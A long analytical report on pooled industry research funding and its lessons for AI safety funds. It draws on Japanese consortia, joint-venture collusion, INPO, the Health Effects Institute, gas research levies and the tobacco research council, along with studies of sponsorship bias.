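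Consortia whose members sold competing products seemed to do worse, but the evidence is weak. The effect was clear in some versions of the analysis. In the strictest version it was still negative but could easily have been due to chance, and in a smaller sample it was positive.

More basic research was strongly associated with better results. Research managers rated their projects on a five-point scale from basic to applied. Consortia typically differed by about half a point, and the more basic ones had roughly a third more growth in their members' patents. This finding comes from a smaller sample and relies on managers' opinions, some of them formed after the managers knew how the project had turned out. It is still striking because one would expect applied research to produce patents sooner.

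Frontier AI developers have very similar technology, which is favourable for a consortium, but they also compete directly, which may be unfavourable. The Japanese data provide little evidence about rivalry that intense. On average, a company competed with another member of its consortium in only about 17% of the product markets it sold in, partly because the government often avoided putting direct rivals together. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other in nearly all of their markets. The finding on basic research is easier to apply to AI, and it favours the kind of work that the Alignment Project funds over tests of current models.

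Larger budgets made surprisingly little difference, and Branstetter and Sakakibara concluded that design matters more than money. Measurement error may partly explain the small difference, because they had to assume that each consortium split its spending equally among its members and across years. Errors of that kind tend to hide a real effect.

Their earlier study, *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998), found that frequent participation in consortia led companies to spend more on research, the opposite of what Irwin and Klenow found for SEMATECH. The two findings can both be right. In interviews, Japanese companies said they set up their own parallel projects when a consortium's technology looked promising, so joint research gave them a reason to do more research of their own.

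Patents would be a bad measure of safety research, since the most useful results are often tests, warnings and published methods that nobody tries to patent. But the design would work with a count of papers, tests and tools. A researcher could match a safety fund's goals to topics, then compare each company's output on those topics before and after joining, relative to companies that stayed out.

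The count could still be misleading. A fund that encourages openness might lead companies to publish work they were already doing, which would look like new research. The reverse happened in Japan, where ownership rules apparently led companies to hold results back. A developer that found a dangerous ability in its model and quietly fixed it would also add nothing to the count.

### Joint research and collusion

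Even a productive consortium can do more harm than good if it helps its members fix prices. Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, looked for signs of this among American companies whose joint ventures were registered under a 1984 law that softened antitrust rules for joint research. The figures here are from the working-paper version, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), which reached the same main conclusion. That version began with 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999.

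Collusion is secret, so the study used market shares to infer it. If joint research lowers the members' costs, they will cut prices, sell more and gain share from companies outside the venture. If the members collude, they will raise prices and sell less, and some of their customers will switch to outsiders. A fall in members' share is therefore a sign that collusion has outweighed any gain in efficiency. The method needs no data on prices or costs, which companies rarely disclose.

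Many companies belonged to several ventures at once. Duso and colleagues therefore measured the share of direct rivals in its industry that a company met across all its ventures. They called a company's network small if this share was in the bottom quarter and large if it was in the top quarter. In a large network, a company met 39% of its rivals on average.

| Kind of participation | Change in market share (percentage points) | Standard error |
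|---|---|---|
| Any venture | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ventures without direct rivals | +3.4 | 2.0 |
| Ventures with direct rivals | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Small network of rivals | +0.4 | 0.8 |
| Medium network of rivals | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Large network of rivals | −2.8 | 1.4 |

On average, joining a venture did not change a company's market share. Companies in large networks of rivals lost 2.8 points, and Duso and colleagues estimated that networks become a problem once they include about 18% of a company's rivals. The estimated gain for companies that worked with non-rivals is uncertain, because its standard error is more than half the estimate.

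To check whether large networks lost share simply because big groups are badly run, Duso and colleagues looked at large networks of non-rivals, which gained share. They also cite Helland and Goeree, who found that fewer companies joined registered ventures after the US government strengthened its leniency programme for cartel members in 1993. That would make sense if some companies had been using the ventures to collude.

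Each member of the Frontier Model Forum meets five rivals there. Five rivals put a company above the 18% threshold unless it has at least 28 direct competitors, and no frontier developer has nearly that many. Meeting the same companies again in the planned Standards Authority would not change the percentage, because the measure counts each rival only once, but it would give the companies more occasions to talk.

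The threshold is only a rough guide, because it averages across very different industries. Duso and colleagues used broad industry categories, with a typical one containing 34 companies. They also treated all contact alike, although companies whose engineers share a laboratory for two years have far more chance to learn about each other's plans than companies that pay into a fund whose administrator picks the projects.

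Like the theory of joint research, the test assumes that research makes products cheaper, which is often untrue of safety research. If the members of a safety consortium held back a model after a worrying safety result and a non-member released one immediately, the members would lose market share, and by this method they would appear to be colluding. To distinguish caution from collusion, a researcher would need to know what the members charged for the models they did release and whether a safety finding explained each delay.

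## Case histories from nuclear power, motor vehicles, gas and tobacco

Spending, patents and market shares are poor measures of whether joint research made anyone safer. The joint bodies in nuclear power, motor vehicles and tobacco all dealt with harm from their industries' own plants or products, so their histories are closer to AI safety research than SEMATECH's is. The gas industry's research was mostly about supply and efficiency, but its funding method dealt with free riding more directly than any AI fund has.

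### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped. Eighteen months earlier a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had caught the problem in time, but nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

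Utility executives later told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that many in the industry had realised by April and May that they needed a way to help one another focus on safety, according to the NRC transcript. In October, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence, as described in *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* from NEI, the industry's trade association. The utilities formally established the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, according to the *our history* page of WANO, the international association that does similar work.

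The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is funded by its members and mainly inspects plants and shares information. It sends teams of engineers, many on loan from other utilities, to examine how each plant is run. It also circulates reports of equipment failures and mistakes so that other plants can learn from them. In 1985 it added an academy that accredits the utilities' training programmes. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential because it expects staff to be more candid with inspectors if their answers are not made public.

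*Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe the industry's poor safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident and INPO's part in changing them. Rees saw the utilities as hostages because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against every plant, so each utility's investment depended on the worst operator in the country. After Three Mile Island, the NRC shut down other companies' reactors of the same make until their owners had made changes. A well-run utility therefore had a selfish reason to pay for better practice at a badly run one.

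The utilities were also financially liable for one another's accidents. Under a law amended in 1975, the owner of each large reactor had to contribute up to $5 million if an accident anywhere in the country caused damage beyond what commercial insurance covered. That was small compared with the cost of a reactor, and fear of losing the right to operate was probably a much stronger motive.

AI developers are exposed to one another's accidents in much the same way, but they compete for the same customers, which makes each less willing to show its rivals how it works. American utilities in 1979 mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so a utility could help a neighbour run its reactor better without losing customers.

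INPO has also had the backing of a regulator, the NRC. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO pressed the owner for years to improve, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and senior executives left. Peer pressure contributed, but it worked much better after the shutdown.

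Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and the country has had no nuclear accident since 1979, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, credits INPO for today's safety and reliability. Some of the credit must go to the NRC, which tightened its rules after the 1979 accident, and no American nuclear utilities were outside INPO to compare with its members. Membership did not prevent every serious lapse. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

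Universal membership may not last, because several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join. INPO has responded by making a commercial case for itself. In Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place argues that INPO's work on safety and reliability has positioned members and new entrants to grow. By Rees's reasoning, established utilities should want the start-ups to join, because a start-up's accident would hurt the utilities too. The same reasoning gives start-ups less reason to join, because a company with no operating reactors has less to lose from another company's accident.

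#### The Electric Power Research Institute

The electric utilities already had a separate research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which they set up in the early 1970s when Congress was considering a federal research agency financed by a charge on electricity. EPRI is a nonprofit that collects money from utilities and pays laboratories, universities and manufacturers to do research. Members help choose the programmes. Some reports are public, while others go only to members or to outsiders who pay for them, so EPRI produces both public goods and club goods.

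After Three Mile Island, EPRI set up a centre to analyse what had gone wrong. EPRI could study how a type of valve fails, while the utilities left it to INPO to judge whether a particular member was maintaining its valves properly. The Frontier Model Forum now combines these two jobs. Researchers can get candid data from a company more easily if their organisation is not also grading it.

### Motor vehicles and the Health Effects Institute

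In 1977 the US Congress made carmakers responsible for showing that new pollution controls did not create health risks. Few people would have believed research that the carmakers paid for and ran themselves, particularly after the government had sued them in 1969 over a pact on pollution controls. The companies had reason to doubt studies by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which wrote the rules. So in 1980 the carmakers and the EPA set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) and agreed to split its costs.

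HEI separates the people who choose research from the people who judge it. HigherGov, a database of government grants and contracts, describes the process in its record of EPA's latest grant. Every five years, HEI consults EPA, the companies and others about what needs studying. A research committee then invites competing proposals, picks the best and oversees the work. The board gives final approval after checking how the committee made its choice. When a study is finished, a separate review committee examines the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes the report and commentary for every study it funds.

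The sponsors can therefore influence what HEI studies but have little chance to influence the results. A carmaker might persuade HEI to study brake dust before exhaust fumes. If the results were bad for the carmaker, it would need to stop publication or soften the commentary, and it has no seat on the committee that writes the commentary. The second committee also protects against a less obvious bias, since people who have chosen a study and supervised it for three years tend to want it to have been worthwhile.

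#### The test of 2000

HEI's best-known project tested this independence. In the 1990s two large studies found that people in American cities with more fine particles in the air died sooner. One, by Harvard researchers, followed adults in six cities for more than a decade and found death rates about 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. The other used American Cancer Society records on roughly half a million people.

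EPA based its 1997 air pollution standards on these studies. Industry groups and lawmakers questioned whether the studies were reliable and demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality. In response, HEI recruited an independent team, gave it access to the private records, and had it audit the data, repeat the original calculations and then try other statistical methods.

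The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) recounts that the reanalysis, published in 2000, confirmed the original findings. But the team also found that the link with early death was stronger among people with less education, and that sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, was associated with mortality in the Cancer Society data.

Tighter standards on fine particles were expensive for vehicle makers, who provided about half of HEI's funding, so the reanalysis is good evidence that the institute could publish results its corporate sponsors disliked. It is weaker evidence of independence from EPA, since the result supported the agency's position. One of HEI's more recent studies provides slight evidence of independence from both. Researchers led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University found that short-term local measures against traffic congestion had done little to prevent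 poor birth outcomes, but that national exhaust rules had probably helped.

#### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* page still describes HEI's support as balanced between EPA and the vehicle industry, but the accounts no longer show that balance for its main air pollution programme.

| Source of revenue ($ million) | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
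| EPA grant for air pollution research | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Industry contributions | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Other | 1.0 | 0.6 |

EPA's total contribution rose from $6.7 million to $7.4 million because it paid for more work on oil and gas production. But that money comes under a contract for specified energy research, so HEI cannot freely move it to a study of exhaust fumes, as it could with a general grant.

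The main grant will stay smaller for several years. EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* records a grant of $25 million over five years, ending in March 2025. The new grant, which began in September 2025, provides $15 million over five years, so the average falls from $5 million a year to $3 million. If industry contributions stay at their current level and mostly support the same programme, companies will pay for nearly two-thirds of it from 2026.

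HEI's committees work the same way whoever pays, and nothing suggests that the companies have gained influence over results. But the companies' bargaining position has improved. When two sponsors with opposing interests each pay half, neither can easily threaten to leave over an unwelcome finding, because the other would be left in charge. HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025 and had $5.9 million of net assets left, so losing its industry money would now be very serious.

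### Gas research paid for by a surcharge

By the early 1970s the United States was short of gas, and federal regulators wanted the gas industry to do more research together. In 1976 the industry formed the Gas Research Institute (GRI), a nonprofit that planned research and paid laboratories, universities and companies to carry it out. Its board included representatives of industry, industrial gas users and the public. GRI had to submit its research plan every year to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates pipelines that cross state lines.

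The money came from a small charge on each unit of gas that member pipelines carried. An MIT study of the future of natural gas puts the charge at 0.12 cents per thousand cubic feet in 1978 and 1.51 cents a decade later. At the higher rate, a household that burned 80,000 cubic feet a year would have paid about $1.20. The charge raised more than $200 million a year for a long period, and over $3 billion in all.

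Advocates of a compulsory levy often treat GRI as a model, but its levy was compulsory for customers, not pipelines. Pipelines could choose whether to join and had little reason not to, because FERC, which regulated their prices, let them add the surcharge on top. Members collected the money from customers and passed it on at no cost to themselves. This reduced free riding among pipelines but did not eliminate it, because those that operated only within Texas were outside FERC's authority and contributed nothing.

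#### What the money bought

GRI's clearest success was coalbed methane, gas trapped in coal seams. The Department of Energy funded early geological research, GRI worked with companies on extraction methods, and Congress gave a tax credit for wells drilled between 1980 and 1992. Coalbed methane grew from almost nothing into a substantial industry. MIT also credits the public and joint programmes with laying a foundation for shale gas by improving ways to measure underground rock, model how gas flows through it and fracture it.

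It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without GRI. The tax credit alone would have encouraged companies to drill, which would have given them a reason to improve their methods. The federal government was funding the credit and the geological work at the same time as GRI was funding the engineering, so no one can separate the effects of the three from production figures.

#### Why the surcharge ended

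The arrangement depended on regulated prices. From the late 1980s, pipelines had to compete for large customers, who could demand discounts. Each member owed GRI a fixed sum every year, even if it collected less than that from its customers. If, for example, a pipeline owed $5 million but collected only $3 million because of discounts, its shareholders had to cover the other $2 million, while a pipeline that had left GRI owed nothing and could still use the research.

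Two pipelines, ANR and United Gas, resigned from GRI for this reason, according to FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997). To keep other members from leaving, FERC approved a settlement in 1993 that let members pay GRI only what they had collected. The settlement kept them in, but it made GRI's income unreliable and shifted more of the cost to customers who got no discount because they had no alternative supplier.

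In 1997 FERC proposed requiring every interstate pipeline, member or not, to charge the levy for "core" research that broadly benefited consumers, such as work on safety, the environment and basic science. GRI had identified about $90 million of such projects. Research that mainly helped one part of the industry would depend on voluntary payments. At a public conference William Hogan, a Harvard professor on GRI's board, had argued that only a mandatory charge would overcome free riding.

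One commissioner, Donald Santa, supported opening the discussion but doubted the premise. He argued that regulators had backed GRI when they controlled gas prices, which they no longer did. He also asked why gas research needed a compulsory charge when EPRI had never had one from FERC. The question was fair, but EPRI's survival shows only that some joint research can attract voluntary funding, not that the amount is right or that members pay for work that mainly protects the public.

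Opposition to the permanent charge forced a compromise (*FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1998). The surcharge would shrink each year and end by 31 December 2004. GRI combined with another research body in 2000 to form the Gas Technology Institute (GTI). In 2004, GTI asked for five more years of funding at $48 million a year, and the American Gas Association and the Department of Transportation supported the request (Lorenzetti, *GTI debates*, 2004).

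Large gas users, producers and consumer advocates opposed GTI's application. GTI argued that it had never signed the 1998 agreement. In its *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004), FERC rejected that argument and found that GTI was GRI under another name and had collected about $200 million under the agreement. FERC also rejected GTI's economic argument that companies would not pay for research whose benefits went to consumers at large. It replied that GTI was already raising some $42 million a year from other sources, and that the industry and its customers would pay for joint research voluntarily if they wanted it.

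Seven years earlier, the same commission had found little evidence that the industry would pay voluntarily for enough research. MIT's account supports that finding, at least on the amount of funding. Government spending did not make up for the lost surcharge, and funding for gas research fell well below its peak and became narrower in scope. This decline does not by itself show that the country lost much. American gas production boomed in the following years, partly because of methods the earlier research had helped to develop.

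A levy also lets the people who pay for research challenge it. In 1989 a federal court told FERC to weigh whether GRI's projects, if they succeeded, would benefit existing customers. That test is a reasonable protection against waste, and research to develop a better furnace can meet it. A levy on AI services to fund research into rare disasters would be harder to defend under the same test, because most of the people protected might not be customers.

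### Tobacco and the management of doubt

In December 1953, after new research had linked cigarettes to cancer, the heads of the leading American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The following month they announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in a newspaper advertisement that ran across the country. They promised to support research into tobacco and health, directed by a scientist of unquestioned integrity and advised by a board of scientists from outside the industry. The companies renamed the committee the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964 and funded it until it closed in the late 1990s under legal settlements with American states.

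The Tobacco Industry Research Committee outwardly resembled a respectable grant fund. Its first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a well-known geneticist and former university president. The advisory board chose among applications from universities and hospitals. Most recipients could publish what they found, and much of their work was competent biology.

The problem was the choice of questions. Many grants went to the basic biology of cancer, or to heredity and other possible causes, and few tested directly what cigarette smoke did to people. Each study could be honest even though the programme served a purpose that its researchers did not share. The companies could cite the grants as proof that they were looking for the truth and, as long as research continued, use the unanswered questions in basic biology to claim that the case against cigarettes was still open.

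A second stream of money, for "special projects", bypassed the advisory board. Company lawyers picked these projects, often to produce evidence or expert witnesses for lawsuits and congressional hearings. Lawyers sometimes intervened in the ordinary research as well. In the early 1970s the council changed Freddy Homburger's funding from a grant to a contract that gave the council a say over publication. Homburger had found growths in the throats of hamsters that breathed smoke, and he later testified that the council had pressed him not to call them cancer.

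The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), after a trial of about nine months, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, and had used the research council to keep up a false controversy about whether smoking caused disease. An appeals court upheld most of her judgment in 2009. This evidence took half a century to obtain, but it is unusually strong for a case history because the court could compel companies to produce internal documents and could test witnesses under oath.

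Kessler also considered evidence of an understanding among the companies that none would do certain biological research on smoking in its own laboratories. If the companies had such an understanding and kept to it, the pool reduced the amount of useful research. A company that has paid into a joint programme can say that it has dealt with the subject, and if the programme avoids the most awkward experiments, nobody does them. A pool's additionality can therefore be negative, and counting its grants and published papers would not show this.

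### Comparing the four industries

| Body | Exposure to one another's failures | Public money | Control of publication | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Very high | None | INPO keeps plant evaluations confidential | Voluntary, with a strong regulator behind it |
| EPRI | High for nuclear work, otherwise modest | Little | EPRI and its members; some reports are public | None |
| HEI | Moderate, through rules that apply to all carmakers | About half until recently | HEI, which publishes every study | None |
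| GRI | Low | Little, but customers paid through regulated prices | GRI, which had to justify its programme to FERC | Customers had to pay; pipelines could leave |
| Tobacco research council | Very high, through lawsuits | None | Mostly the scientists, but lawyers intervened | None |

In both the nuclear power and tobacco industries, one company's actions could harm the others, but this shared risk led the two industries in opposite directions. A utility could remove the danger by running its plant better and still sell electricity, while a tobacco company could not remove it without giving up most of its product. An honest finding by one tobacco company's laboratory would have been evidence against all of them in court, so each had a reason to keep the others quiet.

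AI companies could be in either position, depending on the finding. If a pooled study shows how to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, every developer can adopt the fix and keep selling. If it shows that no known safeguard works on models above a certain level of ability, the companies have the tobacco industry's motive to ask for more research before anyone draws conclusions. A fund's record on the first kind of finding is weak evidence of how it would handle the second.

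Public money helped HEI because EPA wanted answers that the carmakers might not want. The amount mattered less than having a second sponsor that would object if an unwelcome result went unpublished. Philanthropic donors to the AI Safety Fund could do the same, but only if they stay involved after giving. The British government is in a stronger position in the Alignment Project because its own institute runs the grants.

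HEI's rule on publication is the easiest feature for an AI fund to copy. The fund could promise to publish something about every project, including the failures, with a commentary by people who had no part in choosing it. It would need an exception for research on weapons, which carries a risk because tobacco lawyers exploited exceptions. One solution is to let an outside panel with the right expertise decide what is too dangerous to publish. The fund would still publish at least the project's title, its purpose and the panel's reason for withholding the rest.

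A fund needs more than outside scientists on its board to be independent. The tobacco council had such scientists from the start, and their reputations made the scheme more convincing. They controlled one stream of grants, while the companies controlled the overall budget, the second stream and how the research was explained to the public. To check an AI fund for the same problem, one can ask whether any money reaches researchers without independent review, and who writes the summary that legislators read.

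Compulsory funding raised far more money than any of the voluntary AI pools has, but GRI's levy lasted only while regulated prices made it easy to bear. AI developers set their own prices, so a levy on them would be contentious from the start, as GRI's became after deregulation. INPO's example suggests that membership could instead stay formally voluntary while a regulator is tougher on companies that run their operations badly.

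### How far four industries can settle the matter

These four cases are well known because something notable happened in them. Tobacco often comes up in discussions of industry research because it ended in a racketeering judgment, and HEI because it passed a public test. Few historians study joint research bodies that did modest work and closed quietly. If most pooled funds are mildly useful, or mildly useless, these four cases would not show it.

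These cases also cannot show which feature made HEI turn out so differently from the tobacco council. HEI had a co-sponsor with opposing interests, two separate committees and a commitment to publish, and the tobacco council had none of these. Any one of them, or all three together, could explain the difference. To separate their effects, a researcher would need cases that match in most other respects, such as two funds with government money, only one of which promised to publish everything.

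Industry-funded research does not always favour industry, as the Health Effects Institute shows. The Council for Tobacco Research shows that eminent advisers and university grants do not guarantee honest research. The experience of the Gas Research Institute shows that companies may abandon joint research they agree is valuable once paying for it puts them at a disadvantage.

A better sample would select cases by industry instead of by outcome. A researcher could list every joint research body that American companies in regulated industries founded between, say, 1950 and 2000, record how each was funded and who controlled publication, and only then find out what became of it. For the bodies that never ended up in court, the hardest part would be finding out which studies they had decided not to fund.

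## Studies of how company money shapes research

No study seems to have compared AI safety research funded by a company pool with similar research funded by others. Medicine has hundreds of similar comparisons, because most reports of drug trials name the funder and many trials are alike enough to compare. Studies of company funding in AI are newer and mainly cover which topics companies fund and how many academics they support.

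### Five ways to influence a study

Suppose a university team wants to find out whether a popular chatbot makes people dependent on it. The developer, which might not like the answer, has at least five ways to influence the research without anyone falsifying a result.

Company funding's influence on research can start with the wording of the call for proposals. If a fund invites only tests of biological and cyber misuse, a team working on something else has nothing to apply for, and the fund's records will not show a rejection.

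When a call for proposals is broader, the choice of grantees matters more. A company can pick researchers whose methods already tend to produce convenient answers and then leave them alone. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection" and gives an example from heart research. Drug companies supported scientists who could have been entirely sincere but whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and the money helped those scientists rise in their profession.

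Control over data gives a company influence even over research it doesn't pay for. The chatbot team needs records of real conversations, and only the developer has them. When Meta worked with academics on a study of social media in the 2020 US election, every experimental design needed Meta's approval, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta also ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to putting filters on a factory only while someone measures its pollution. In another Meta programme, academics waited almost two years for data, which turned out to omit nearly half of the users with known political preferences. There is no sign that Meta left them out on purpose, but the academics could not check the data for themselves.

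A company may also ask to review a paper before publication. It can have good reasons, such as protecting users' privacy or removing details that would help someone build a weapon, but it can also use the review to press for softer wording. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" on certain subjects. Those instructions covered employees, so we can only guess whether academics' grant-funded work goes through similar checks.

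Finally, a team that hopes for another grant may drop an awkward question without anyone asking it to. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding from a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after students there helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Hope of renewal is probably the hardest of the five influences to measure. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a paper on early-career funding from the alcohol industry, points out that little research has examined how scientists decide whether to seek industry money.

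### Results in medicine and nutrition

The standard evidence on whether company funding affects study results is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. It combines 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

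| Outcome in company-sponsored studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that company-sponsored studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often as the others. If 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The range for harms is so wide that sponsorship could have had a large effect in either direction, or none.

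The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug. A careful reviewer using those checks would have missed the difference. Some of it may come from the choice of comparison, since a drug can beat a placebo and still be worse than a rival's product. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company, or with a different dose of itself.

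Company-funded trials may also succeed more often because companies pay mainly for trials of drugs they already have good reason to believe in. The Cochrane comparison can't fully separate this from bias. But selective funding doesn't easily explain why sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often.

The AI Safety Fund mixes company and philanthropic money, so trials with mixed funding are particularly relevant. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). The lower rate is mildly encouraging for pools with outside donors. But 80% is still high, and the difference may arise because companies seek partners mostly for trials whose outcome is less certain.

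The gap is wider in nutrition. In ten leading journals in 2018, 55.6% of articles with food industry involvement had findings that favoured the industry, compared with 9.7% of a sample of articles without it, according to *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles*. The share with unfavourable findings was similar in both groups. This looks more like companies adding favourable findings than suppressing unfavourable ones, although a study that a company had suppressed would not appear in either group.

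None of these percentages carries over to AI safety. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to work. An AI developer might want its own model to score low on a test of biological knowledge, so that it can release the model without extra safeguards, but be happy for a rival's model to score high. Donors to a pool can therefore want different results from the same study, though they are more likely to share an interest in which questions researchers ask.

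### The choice of questions

The health researcher Lisa Bero and her colleagues reviewed 36 studies, from several fields, of how sponsors influence research agendas. She described the review at a National Academies workshop, whose proceedings were published as *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Nineteen of the studies compared the topics that different sponsors paid for, and showed that industry tended to favour products, processes and activities it could sell. Ten used surveys or interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that a sponsor could affect their priorities. The other seven drew on internal company documents and are the best evidence of intent, because they describe strategies for moving whole fields towards topics that helped companies in court or in policy debates.

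Research on food shows how company money can shape a field even when the studies are sound. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues in which 40% of industry-sponsored projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of problems such as obesity, while 10% looked at highly processed food. Exercise is worth studying, but if companies pay for four times as many studies of exercise as of highly processed food, readers may come to think that exercise matters four times as much.

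Company money may have shaped research on social media in a similar way. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms behave. Company money could be moving attention from the product to its users, but the pattern could also arise because researchers who run experiments on sharing need more help from the platforms.

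The ties were also concentrated, with a tenth of the authors accounting for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Editors with company ties handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors. AI safety is also a small field, and a fund that repeatedly supports the same few teams could influence which papers get published, even if it never asks to review them.

### What AI companies study and what they neglect

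Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They checked the public records of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had received such money.

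That second figure is often cited as evidence that companies have bought the critics of AI. But Abdalla and Abdalla's tables show the same share, 58%, for everyone who worked on AI (48 of 83). Companies were funding AI researchers in general rather than singling out ethicists. Funding was unknown for another 118 professors. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies meant to distort research. They point out that the tobacco companies' motives came to light only through litigation, and nothing comparable has happened to technology companies. Their count shows how many professors might have a reason to be careful, but not whether any of them were.

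Estimates of company funding depend heavily on the method. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted only papers that acknowledged company money, and found that these made up about 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022. This method misses earlier grants to the same authors, which Abdalla and Abdalla included, and any funding that authors did not disclose.

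In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by researchers at five AI companies and six American universities. The companies concentrated on training models to behave well and on testing them before release. Among all the companies' generative AI papers, not just those on safety and reliability, only 4% dealt with subjects where deployed systems carry high risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

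The universities' figure was 6%, so academics neglected these subjects almost as much. The two groups differed more on individual subjects. By Strauss and colleagues' counts, the share of papers on hallucinations and other errors, which annoy paying customers, was about twice as large for companies as for universities. The share on misinformation, which mostly harms other people, was about a third as large. Auditing and disclosure each made up less than half a percent of both groups' papers. These counts rely on keywords in titles and abstracts, and on what companies chose to publish. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation helped fund both the study and the AI Safety Fund, so at least one of the fund's donors pays for research that criticises AI companies.

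Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Methods for using human feedback accounted for 39% and interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, for 24%. None of the papers was about the safety of interacting agents. Delaney and colleagues tried to allow for unpublished work by considering whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They expected companies to stay weakly motivated to research interacting agents, build deliberately flawed models to study, and design systems that are safe from the start. Google DeepMind's 2026 call for research on interacting agents suggests that such predictions can go out of date quickly.

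Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched company documents and leading AI conferences for work on addiction to AI systems and on loss of skills from relying on them. Among about 18,000 articles in 2025, they found 10 on threats to users' thinking and mental health. They suggest three possible reasons for the small number: industry has captured academic research, these harms are hard to measure, and researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress. They did not compare academics with and without company money, so their figures fit any of these explanations.

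### The fund's 11 grants by topic

The projects in the AI Safety Fund's second round can be sorted in a similar way by title alone. For comparison, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,182 were mainly about AI safety in a fairly narrow sense.

| Topic | Fund's grants, December 2025 | Conference safety papers, 2020–2025 |
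|---|---|---|
| Biological and cyber misuse, dangerous abilities | 7 | 12 |
| Scheming and monitoring | 1 | 32 |
| Resistance to attack | 1 | 549 |
| Interacting agents | 2 | 19 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 0 | 398 |
| Alignment theory | 0 | 37 |
| Auditing | 0 | 13 |

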